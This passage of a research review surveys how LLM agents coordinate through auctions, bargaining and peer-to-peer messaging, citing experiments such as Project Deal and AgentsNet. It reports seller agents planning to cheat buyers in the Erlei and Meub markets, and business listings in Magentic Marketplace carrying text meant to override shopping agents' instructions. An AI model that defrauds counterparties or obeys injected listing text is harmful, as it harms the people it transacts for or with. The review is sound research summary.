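Now suppose each agent knows, before bidding, whether it can do this particular task, and gets paid only if it succeeds. An agent that can do the task bids its cost and one that cannot stays out. The cheap agent wins whenever it is capable, and the better one wins when only it is capable, so the market yields

*p*ₗ(*v* − *c*ₗ) + (1 − *p*ₗ)*p*ₕ(*v* − *c*ₕ).

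For example, suppose a completed task is worth $10. The cheap agent costs $1 and solves 60% of tasks, and the better one costs $3 and solves 80%.

| Rule | Tasks completed | Average cost | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheap agent | 60% | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Always the better agent | 80% | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| Both at once | 92% | $4.00 | $5.20 |
| Market | 92% | $1.56 | $7.64 |

Fradkin and Krishnan prove that the market never does worse than the other three rules as long as the task is worth more than either agent costs. The market avoids sending a task to the wrong agent, paying two agents for one result, and paying for an attempt at a task that no agent can complete.

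The market's advantage comes entirely from what the agents know about each task. If they knew only their average success rates, the cheap agent would have to bid $1/0.6 ≈ $1.67 to cover its failures, and the better agent would have to bid $3/0.8 = $3.75. The cheap agent would win every time, and the market would be worth the same $5.00 as fixed assignment. The proof compares markets only with rules that treat every task alike, so it does not show that markets beat good central planning. A central router that could tell which agent suited which task would do just as well.

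Fradkin and Krishnan argue that even an operator cannot fully predict which tasks a model will solve. This responds to the possible objection that prices have little private knowledge to reveal, because only a few leading models exist and their operator can observe them directly. An agent run by another company also comes with tools, instructions and stored data that the buyer cannot see. An agent's rough estimate of its own abilities is enough if it gives the principal new information.

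### How well models predict their own success

Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether models have such a signal, using 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects with tests that check each fix. For every task, each of six models estimated its probability of success in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use.

| Model | Average stated probability | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens |
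|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

The models' success rates differ by about five percentage points at most, but their stated probabilities differ by more than thirty. Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, though their stated probabilities made Gemini look far better. Fradkin and Krishnan also scored each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Only the two Claude models scored better than a forecaster that gives the average success rate for every task.

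All six models used more tokens than they forecast, and Gemini used 31 times its forecast. The set-up may explain part of the gap. The models could run tests and revise their work over many turns, so a forecast that assumed a single pass would be far too low. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may forecast more accurately.

### Why overconfidence wins work

An agent's stated probability has a large effect on its bid. Suppose it receives a payment *b* if it succeeds, pays a penalty if it fails, and bears its running cost either way. With success probability *p*, its expected profit is

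*pb* − (1 − *p*) × penalty − cost.

Setting this to zero gives the lowest payment at which the agent expects to break even:

*b* = (cost + penalty × (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

If attempting a task costs $0.10 and failing it incurs a $2 penalty, an agent that states a success probability of *p* = 0.80 bids (0.10 + 0.40)/0.80, or about $0.63. One that states 0.93 bids (0.10 + 0.14)/0.93, or about $0.26. If both actually succeed 80% of the time, the overconfident agent wins every auction decided by price, and if it is paid its own bid, it loses about 29 cents per task on average. The penalty is meant to deter agents that are likely to fail, but it deters overconfident agents less because they underestimate how often they will pay it.

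Fradkin and Krishnan computed bids in this way from the stated probabilities and token forecasts. Each model bid alone against a random price between $0 and $1, won if its bid was lower, and received the random price. Because the payment did not depend on the bid, a model could not gain by misstating its break-even point. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and earned $0.30 per task, while GPT-5.2 won 5.4% and earned less than a cent. Each would have earned about $0.39 if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Underconfidence therefore lost more money than overconfidence here, but Gemini had no rivals to take work from.

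Giving the models their own records helped only in part. Fradkin and Krishnan added a note to each prompt with the model's success rate on the other tasks, its usual over- or underconfidence, and its usual error in forecasting tokens. The average stated probability of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%, but average auction profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The models remained weak at telling apart the tasks they were more and less likely to complete. A bidder that states 79% for every task may be right on average, but it doesn't help a buyer decide which tasks to send it.

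### A market against a central router

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a market on 50 of the tasks, with all six models competing for each one. A model submitted an asking price and a probability of success, and a program scored the bid as

*p* × (value of the task − asking price) − (1 − *p*) × penalty − expected cost.

The highest score won. If the first attempt failed, a different model made a second and final attempt. Each attempt was a single proposed fix, and the model could not run tests. The operator paid all the running costs, so no independent supplier put money at risk. For this reason, Fradkin and Krishnan describe the system as market-like, not as a real market.

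| System | Tasks solved, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, two attempts | 24 |
| Central router with the same six models | 27 |
| Market, matched rerun | 23 |
| Market in which bidders saw their own records | 28 |

The market scored higher than GPT-5.2 in the first two rows, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.3). Even a real difference might not be due to bidding, because the market also had six models to choose from and sent every retry to a new one, whereas GPT-5.2 had to retry its own failures. Models that fail on different tasks can raise the total under almost any rule for assigning work.

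Replacing the market with a router separates these explanations. The router was a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which read the tasks and information about the workers and assigned the work directly. The six models, their time limits and the way they did the work stayed the same. If bidding had produced the gain, the gain should have disappeared without it, but the models solved 27 tasks with the router, four more than with the market in the matched rerun. Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that the first run's advantage came mainly from having varied models.

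Even that conclusion is tentative. The two market runs used nominally the same system but differed by six tasks, more than the market's original lead over GPT-5.2. The market averaged 26 solved tasks over both runs, so 50 tasks are too few to rank it against either the router or the single model. The rerun does show one way bidding goes wrong. Gemini's confident bids won it more of the work, but it often failed, and better-suited models didn't get those tasks. Bidders that had seen their own records solved 28 tasks, which fits this account, but that result also falls between the scores of the two runs.

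The choice of tools mattered far more than who assigned the work. In the richer environment used for the success rates above, GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the same 50 tasks.

### Correcting the bids from outside

If agents cannot judge themselves, a program can adjust what they report. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, tested this approach on reasoning tasks. A planner splits a question into steps, and each agent rates from 0 to 1 how confident it is of completing a step. A calibrator, trained on how often agents were right on similar public questions, converts this rating into a more realistic probability *p̂*. The bid is then

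*p̂*^γ − β × cost,

where cost combines price and speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how much cost matters. The constant γ, which is at most 1, can be set to make small differences between high probabilities count for less. The highest bid wins the step.

Suppose γ = 1 and β = 0.1. One agent reports a confidence of 0.95 and has a cost of 0.2, and another reports 0.85 with a cost of 0.5. Their bids are 0.93 and 0.80, so the first agent wins. If past results show that the first agent is right 60% of the time when it reports such confidence and the second 80%, replacing the reported confidence with these rates changes the bids to 0.58 and 0.75, and the second agent wins.

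Zhou and colleagues gave the auction two models for each benchmark and compared it with the stronger of the two working alone.

| Benchmark | Stronger model alone | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
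| SPIQA (questions on scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (maths with pictures) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

The auction did worse than the single model on four of the five benchmarks when it used raw confidence, but better on all five when it used calibrated confidence. Bidding explains little of some of these leads. The lead on AIME is about one problem, since the benchmark has only 30. On MMLU-Pro, splitting questions into steps raised accuracy to 70.0% without an auction, and 1.2 of the remaining 1.9 points came from telling the calibrator which earlier answers were correct.

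The large gain on SPIQA is more convincing. One model was much better at finding the relevant material and the other at strict reasoning. The auction gave most of the searching to the first and many of the harder reasoning steps to the second. The calibrator had also trained on other SPIQA questions. For SciCode it had trained on competitive programming, and the auction barely beat the single model. So calibration seems to need a record of similar work, which a new agent or an unusual task will not have.

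No money changes hands in Agora. A central program holds the records, computes the bids and picks the winner, so Agora is close to a router that first asks each agent for its opinion. Other recent designs also rely less on the bidder's own judgement. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), an agent's bid is its plan for the task, and a jury of all the agents, including the bidder, helps assess the plan's value. Performance fell when the designers excluded the bidder's own assessment. Fradkin and Krishnan do not count this design as a literal market, because the agents never set prices based on their own chances of success and costs. *IEMAS* (2026) keeps a two-sided auction with payments, but the platform predicts each agent's cost and quality before the auction runs.

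In Bhatt and colleagues' system, an agent compares the cost of doing a subtask itself with another agent's price, adding allowances for delay and risk. The saving was 41.8% in simulations and 20.3% in a trial on 240 real tasks. But when the agents stopped making occasional random choices, the saving on real tasks fell to 1.9%. Comparing prices and skills achieved almost nothing by itself, which Bhatt and colleagues treat as a critical weakness of their method.

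### Auctions for the right to speak

Agents can also bid to have their messages read, which limits how much the agents in a large debate must read. *Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) holds an auction in each round of discussion. Every agent drafts a message, and a small network trained on past results predicts how much the message would help the group. Each bid is the message's predicted value relative to the other drafts, divided by the message's length. An auctioneer then picks the set of messages that has the highest total bid while staying within a token budget.

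Winners pay for the harm they do to others, a rule that economists call the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Suppose the budget is 100 tokens and three agents make these offers:

| Agent | Bid | Message length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60 tokens |
| B | 5 | 50 tokens |
| C | 4 | 50 tokens |

B and C fit together and total 9, so they win. Without B, the best choice would have been A's message, worth 6. With B, the other winner, C, contributes 4, so B's payment, a penalty applied during training, is 6 − 4 = 2. By the same reasoning, C's penalty is 6 − 5 = 1. Raising a bid does not directly raise the bidder's own penalty, which removes the usual reason to bid below a message's true value. The penalties teach agents to keep quiet when a message is not worth its length.

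On grade-school maths, Fan and colleagues report 96.2% accuracy using 6.2 million tokens. Debate reached 90.2% with 22 million tokens, and a single agent reached 85.4% with 3.5 million. Agents also adapted to the token budget. On MMLU, they stayed silent in 33–40% of cases when tokens were scarce and in 3–6% when they were plentiful.

The auction's accuracy depended on the quality of its valuations. When Fan and colleagues replaced the trained predictions with a simple rule, such as bidding by message length, accuracy on the maths questions fell to 86.4%, barely above the single agent. The test design also favoured selective communication. The researchers split essential information among the agents so that none could solve a problem alone, and they used an old version of GPT-4. The results support using auctions when each agent holds a different piece of the answer and past results can train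 the bidding, but they provide little evidence about agents that all start with the same information.

### Trading on an answer

Market making puts a price on the answer itself. In a prediction market, people buy and sell claims about a question, and the price estimates the probability that a claim is true. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this with two copies of one model. The market maker states a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader then writes an argument chosen to move this probability as far as possible, and the market maker gives a new estimate. They continue until the last three estimates are within 0.2 of one another or the market maker has given ten estimates.

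The idea is that an estimate reflects the available reasons once no further argument can change it. The stopping rule applies this only loosely, since successive estimates of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.60 would end the process even though the answer switched from yes to no and back.

Gho and colleagues compared the market maker's final judgement with its first on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the set. The GPT and Llama families gained less, and both lost about a point on questions of justice. Among individual models, Qwen 8B gained over 11 points on every set, while GPT-OSS-20B did worse on four of the five. Very small models gained little, perhaps because they could not use the arguments well, and the largest often had less room to improve.

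A run can take up to 19 model calls, ten by the market maker and nine by the trader, whereas the first judgement takes one. The gains therefore do not show that trading beats an independent vote with the same amount of computation, and convergent debate often does worse than such a vote. Gho and colleagues also report up to 8% higher accuracy than debate, but add that debate sometimes improved more over its own starting point.

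No agent in this market buys anything or loses money on a bad trade. The trader aims to move the estimate, whether towards the truth or away from it, so the market maker must reject misleading arguments, much as a judge must in adversarial debate. Gho and colleagues assumed good faith on both sides and did not test a trader that set out to deceive.

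## Bargaining: agents that negotiate for different owners

In most of the auctions above, one operator wrote the rules, paid the costs and could have assigned the work itself. When a buyer and a seller each send their own agent, nobody has that authority. Neither principal can make the other accept a price, and each has information it would rather hide, such as how urgently it needs the deal. The case for negotiation is that it needs no shared authority, because terms take effect only if both sides accept them. The right to walk away protects each principal from a deal worse than no deal, as long as its agent can recognise one.

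### Reservation prices, surplus and impasse

A reservation price is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. If the buyer's reservation price is *b*, the seller's is *s* and they agree on a price *p*, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. Their combined gain, called the surplus, is *b* − *s* whatever the price. An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal, so neither side gains anything.

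Suppose the workshop's room agent can spend up to 3,000 euros, and the venue's agent will accept no less than 2,400. Neither agent has access to the other's limit. The venue's agent asks for 3,300, and the room agent offers 2,200. The venue's agent comes down to 3,000, the room agent goes up to 2,500, and they settle on 2,800. The organiser gains 200 euros of the 600-euro surplus, and the venue gains 400.

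Price is rarely the only term. Suppose setting up the room the evening before is also worth 300 euros to the organiser and would cost the venue 50. Adding this to the contract for 150 euros would raise the organiser's gain from 200 to 350 and the venue's from 400 to 500. The deal the agents closed without it missed 250 euros of possible gain and gave the venue two thirds of the gain it did produce. An experiment that measures how often agents close deals, how efficient those deals are or how fairly they divide the gain may reveal little about the other two.

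An impasse is the right result when the limits do not overlap, for instance if the venue needs at least 3,100 euros. When they do overlap, an impasse is a waste, but even agents with fair instructions can reach one. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) analyses two agents that follow the same rule for sharing the surplus but have different estimates of what the purchase is worth to the buyer. Suppose both agents know the venue's limit of 2,400 euros and insist on half the surplus. The room agent values the room at 3,000 and will pay at most 2,700. The venue's agent believes the room is worth 3,400 to the organiser and will accept no less than 2,900. They do not trade, although any price between 2,400 and 3,000 would benefit both.

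Openness would solve this problem, but it is risky. Yang and Nyarko (2026) explain in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the side that discloses can be exploited. If the room agent mentions that the invitations have already gone out, the venue's agent can hold out for a higher price.

### Whether agents close deals

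Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether agents could trade real goods on behalf of real people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents posted offers and haggled on Slack, with no fixed protocol and no chance for their owners to intervene. One agent, working from an interview of less than ten minutes, bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In total, the agents listed more than 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

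This was a friendly market of volunteers from one office, but agents also reach a deal in most negotiations in controlled tests. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 2,160 baseline negotiations over supply contracts, in which nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of themselves. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated online business, only 73 of 12,060 concluded negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. That count excludes the 10.9% of sessions that agents opened and never resumed.

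A high agreement rate can include deals that should not have been made. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, includes negotiations in which no price suits both sides, and counts any agreement in them as an error. When a deal was possible, the leading models nearly always reached one, but they differed in how much of the surplus they won.

Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract with a negative expected profit. The most capable models always followed this instruction, but the weakest group accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 36.2%. In about four in five of these contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn.

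Such a mistake is easy to make. Suppose a shop sells a product for $60 and expects demand of 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10. If it orders 40 units, multiplying price by expected demand gives revenue of $2,400. But the shop will sell fewer than 40 when demand falls short, and it cannot sell more than 40 when demand is higher. It will therefore sell about 36 units on average, for $2,160. An agent that expected $2,400 could agree to pay $2,300 for the order and lose about $140 on average.

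Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found other costly errors when nine mostly older models haggled over cars, electronics and homes. Buyers using the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded their budgets in 11.8% of cases, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Some sellers accepted less than the goods had cost them. Some buyers revealed a generous budget early and then paid more than the list price because the seller aimed for that budget. Others kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its final price, until they reached the 30-round limit.

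A separate program can prevent some of these losses by checking every contract against the principal's limits before it takes effect. Liang and Xu recommend this for weaker models. The check would not help a buyer that overpays within its budget. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first affordable price, and got smaller discounts than buyers with less to spend.

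### How much of the possible gain they capture

In the bargaining game Liang and Xu studied, a buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. Liang and Xu compared their agents with the game's equilibrium, in which each side does as well as it can given its beliefs about the other.

| Negotiators | Deals closed | Share of possible surplus | Average rounds |
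|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 |
| Middle group | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 |
| Weakest group | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.25 |

These contracts were close to efficient, but the agents took more than twice as long as the equilibrium to reach them. Each extra round in the game multiplies a side's profit by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in round three is worth 0.9² = 81% of the same deal in round one, and with 0.7 it is worth 49%. After discounting, the agents captured 66.2% of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test, since a round between agents takes only seconds. Delay would matter more if a manager had to approve every offer.

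Efficiency also depends on finding the right partner. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied this in a simulated market built at Microsoft, with agents on both sides. Assistant agents represent customers, and service agents represent restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches the listings, questions some of the businesses, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The customer's gain is

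value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it does not. A customer who values a certain meal with parking at $40 gains $22 by getting it for $18, but loses $18 if the restaurant has no parking. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains.

When the search tool returned the three best matches for each customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower when the agents had to write their own queries and work through ordinary search results. The leading companies' models still achieved higher welfare than a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu and ignoring requirements such as parking.

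When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them but did no better.

The order in which offers arrived had a larger effect. Agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first acceptable offer is harmless if all the offers are alike, but it rewards a business more for replying quickly than for improving its price or quality. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a more recent audit of AI shopping agents, also reports a strong bias towards whichever option comes first, and *PriceBench* (2026) measures a model's preferences only if the model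 first passes a check for order effects. A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding back all offers until a deadline, but this would not make agents compare the offers properly.

Bansal and colleagues also tested businesses whose descriptions contained misleading claims or text meant to override an agent's instructions. These descriptions had almost no effect on agents that used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they diverted payments from agents that used GPT-4o or either of two smaller open models.

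Agents can also miss gains, such as the evening set-up in the room example, within a single negotiation. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds that agents can usually state what the other side wants but do not use this knowledge to trade concessions over several turns. A template for proposing exchanges made their offers clearer but no more effective.

A neutral intermediary may be able to recover some of the missing value. Yang and Nyarko had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. After each pair agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revision, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted in 87% of pairs. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. Disclosure is safer after the price is fixed, because a buyer who then reveals an urgent deadline no longer has to pay more for it. The negotiators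 were people, so it is not yet known whether agents would reveal as much. Each side must also trust the intermediary with its secrets.

### What happens to people with weaker agents

A deal can be efficient and still one-sided, because when two agents bargain only over price, whatever one side gives up goes to the other. To test whether more capable models got better terms, Anthropic ran four versions of its marketplace at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants exchanged real goods based on the deals in one of the all-Opus markets, and didn't learn how the four differed until the end.

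For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. People also completed about two more deals each when Opus represented them. In two of the markets, the same two people traded a broken folding bike, which sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

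Participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 preferred Haiku's. The group was too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus, since at least 20 of the 28 would have had to choose it for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. These participants could also compare the results of all four markets, whereas someone who sees only their own deal is much less likely to spot a bad price.

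Better instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this did not significantly affect how much they sold or what they paid. Their goods sold for about $6 more, mainly because these sellers had asked for higher prices to begin with.

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, sellers lost more than buyers did by using a weaker model. Compared with negotiations in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, buyers with weaker models paid 1–2% more, while sellers with weaker models received 7–14% less.

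Liang and Xu also found that when two OpenAI models bargained, the stronger one won more of the surplus. GPT-5.2 kept 64.8% when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which kept 47.7% when it sold to GPT-5.2. But capability predicted results poorly across companies. When each company's most capable model bargained with the others', Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27.3% of the surplus as a seller, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9%. A principal who picks a model for its general ability may therefore get one that negotiates poorly in its role.

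How much each side lost by waiting affected the division more than the choice of model did. In the baseline negotiations, buyers received 40.2% of the surplus when they lost much more from delay than the seller, and 70.9% when the seller lost much more. In equilibrium, they would have received about 13% and 91%. Because the agents tended toward even splits, the side that lost more from delay got more than its equilibrium share, and the other side's principal got less than it could have by holding out.

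How hard an agent should press its advantage is partly a question of professional ethics. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

### Sellers who know more than buyers

A buyer can also be the weaker side because it cannot judge what it is buying. A car owner often cannot tell whether a repair was necessary. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such markets with four sellers and four buyers, all GPT-5.1 agents. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small or a large problem, and only the sellers can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, who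 can instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

In one-round markets with no rules against cheating, buyers stayed out unless the researchers had told the sellers to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. Making sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem brought every buyer into the market. Sellers could still overcharge, and often did, but a buyer could no longer end up paying for a treatment that failed.

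A weaker rule, which made sellers charge for the treatment they actually provided, exposed a flaw in the buyers' reasoning. Sellers with no special objective charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. They earned 4 − 2 = 2 on the cheap treatment but only 7 − 6 = 1 on the expensive one, so they had a reason to provide the cheap one every time. A buyer who worked this out would expect to gain ½ × 10 − 4 = 1 by entering, less than the 1.6 from staying out. All the buyers entered anyway, and the sellers generally planned to cheat them.

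Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and nearly all the buyers entered. But the buyers kept watching prices and ignoring the sellers' incentives. Fraud persisted, and letting buyers recognise individual sellers had mixed effects.

Protections that work for people may not work for agents. In repeated markets with no rules and anonymous sellers, Erlei and Meub's agents achieved 47% of the possible gain, compared with 13% for people in an earlier experiment. This was partly because the agents traded at lower prices. Requiring sellers to charge for the treatment they had provided raised people's share to 34% but lowered the agents' to 9%.

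Instructing the sellers to care only about fairness worked much better. In the markets without rules, it almost eliminated inadequate treatment and raised the gain to 89% of the maximum possible. But the sellers then only broke even, so a business would have little reason to give its agent that instruction. Buyers might instead demand proof of how a seller's agent behaves. Xie shows that such proof can restore trade only if it covers the point in dispute. For example, a garage's agent could prove that it followed its pricing rules, but the car owner would still not know whether the repair was necessary.

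## Peer-to-peer exchange: agents that organise themselves

Agents that share a goal can tell one another what they know and divide the work as they go. They don't need the offers and contracts that agents bargaining for different owners rely on because either side may refuse. Supporters of peer-to-peer exchange argue that the group survives the loss of any one agent, that no agent has to wait for a busy coordinator, and that agents can take whatever roles the task needs.

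In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) timed Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code on a long programming task that its main agent divided among subagents. The main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for them. The subagents had no information about one another's work, so a discovery by one could help the others only after the main agent relayed it, possibly with details missing.

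A coordinator is also a single point of failure. Habiba and Khan (2025) argue in *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* that no agent is irreplaceable when information can spread by many routes. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) argues that assigning roles in advance copies a human limitation that agents do not have. People keep fixed jobs partly because retraining is slow, whereas a language model can work as an architect on one task and an analyst on the next without retraining.

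### Messages between neighbours

The AgentsNet benchmark uses synchronous message passing, the strict form of direct exchange between neighbours. Grötschla and colleagues run it as follows:

1. Each agent receives the task, its neighbours' names and the number of rounds.
2. All agents write at the same time, with a separate message for each neighbour they want to contact.
3. A program delivers the messages, and the agents read them before writing again.
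4. After the last round, each agent gives its own final answer.

If the two most distant agents are *D* links apart, a message takes *D* rounds to travel between them. For tasks that involve the whole network, Grötschla and colleagues allow 2*D* + 1 rounds, enough for a message and a reply.

A small colouring problem shows what can go wrong. Suppose four agents stand in a line, and each must choose one of three groups, different from its neighbours' groups. Each agent sees only the agents next to it. No agent has more than two neighbours, so at least one group is always free. All four start in group 1, then move at the same time to the lowest-numbered group that no neighbour occupies. That is group 2 for all of them, so they clash again and all move back to group 1. Each move would have worked if the neighbours had stayed where they were.

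| Round | Groups of A, B, C, D if all move at once | Groups if earlier names choose first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, –, –, – |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, –, – |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1, – |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 2 |

Giving the agents an order of priority breaks the loop. In the right-hand column, each agent waits until its neighbours with earlier names have chosen. However, only one agent acts in each round, so the group loses the speed of working in parallel.

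With only two groups, the agents can get stuck even if neighbours never move at the same time. A and D need to choose different groups, but they are not neighbours and cannot see each other, so both might choose group 1 at the start. B must then choose group 2 to avoid A, and C must choose group 2 to avoid D, but B and C are neighbours and cannot share a group.

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad et al., 2025) tested whether language models can escape such loops. Agents in rings of 3, 5 or 11 each chose one of two colours, so at least one clash between neighbours was unavoidable. They could see their neighbours' colours but could not send messages. Agents using OpenAI's o3 wrote themselves notes to wait a turn before switching. Averaged over a whole run, they removed 58–73% of the avoidable clashes, depending on the ring, while agents using the small model GPT-4.1 Nano removed less than 5%.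 A simple program in which each agent reconsidered its colour with a probability of 30% removed 75–83%, but it made things worse after reaching a good state more often than o3 did. In a brief trial with the newer GPT-5.1, an agent proposed using identity numbers to decide who moves, a standard technique in distributed computing.

### AgentsNet and help from classical algorithms

AgentsNet consists of five classic problems from distributed computing. A group passes only if all its agents' final answers fit together. These are the shares of groups that passed in 2025, with networks of 4 to 16 agents:

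| Task | What the agents must do | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All choose the same value, 0 or 1 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Leader election | Exactly one agent declares itself leader | 89% | 96% | 86% |
| Matching | Form pairs until no two neighbours are both unpaired | 75% | 55% | 12% |
| Vertex cover | Choose coordinators so that every link touches one and none is superfluous | 73% | 40% | 22% |
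| Colouring | Join groups so that no neighbours share one | 62% | 58% | 5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average, 80%, though all these models are now well behind the leading ones. Agents could nearly always agree on one value, in a version of consensus that assumes no agent is faulty. They had much more trouble making different choices that fit together. A single error makes the whole group fail, so although 96% of neighbouring pairs in groups using Gemini 2.5 Pro chose different colours in the colouring task, only 62% of the groups had no clash at all. Every task became harder as groups grew, and with the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash, success on all five fell to nearly zero at 100 agents.

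The transcripts show agents relying on outdated information. In one matching task, neighbours Kyle and Dorothy each told the other that they were pairing up with someone else. Both plans fell through, but the two agents didn't write to each other again, and both finished alone. In other runs, agents accepted a neighbour's false description of the network, or agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. But one agent, unprompted, warned two of its neighbours when it noticed that they were about to join the same group.

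*Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents do better when given parts of a classical algorithm. In the colouring version, agents propose a group, settle clashes by a tie-breaking rule and then commit. Some agents received only descriptions of the algorithm's helper functions, such as the one for proposing a group. Others received those functions in pseudocode (a program outline written for people), the outline of the main procedure, or the complete algorithm. The table gives the average error for 16-agent networks using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error is ln(1 + *m*²), where *m* is the number of mistakes, so one mistake scores 0.69 and three score 2.30.

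| Guidance | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| Helper functions, described in words | 0.55 | 0.78 | 2.21 |
| Helper functions, in pseudocode | 0.34 | 0.80 | 3.03 |
| Main procedure only | 1.05 | 1.85 | 2.34 |
| Complete algorithm | 0.76 | 2.61 | 3.48 |

Every kind of guidance helped with colouring, but the complete algorithm made the agents worse at the other two tasks. Rachmut and colleagues conclude that agents do best when they know what each step should achieve and can work out some of the details themselves. The evidence is strongest in colouring, since many of the other differences are within the margin of error. Guidance also reduced errors with the small model Llama 3.1 8B but made little difference with Qwen 2.5 7B. No group using either model produced a fully correct solution to these tasks.

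An ordinary program running the same algorithm solved every case. There is little reason to use language models for a problem that can be specified this precisely. Rachmut and colleagues see a use for them where the instructions are incomplete or informal, which a classical algorithm cannot handle.

### Agreement without negotiation

Agents may need very few messages if they can predict one another's choices. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested this with two to six simulated robots on a grid. Each robot had to reach a different goal, and the team's score depended on when the last one arrived. Every robot's agent had the full map and a table of distances. The agents ranked the goals and exchanged their rankings once. If several robots wanted the same goal, each of their agents then named the robot that should get it, without consulting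 the others.
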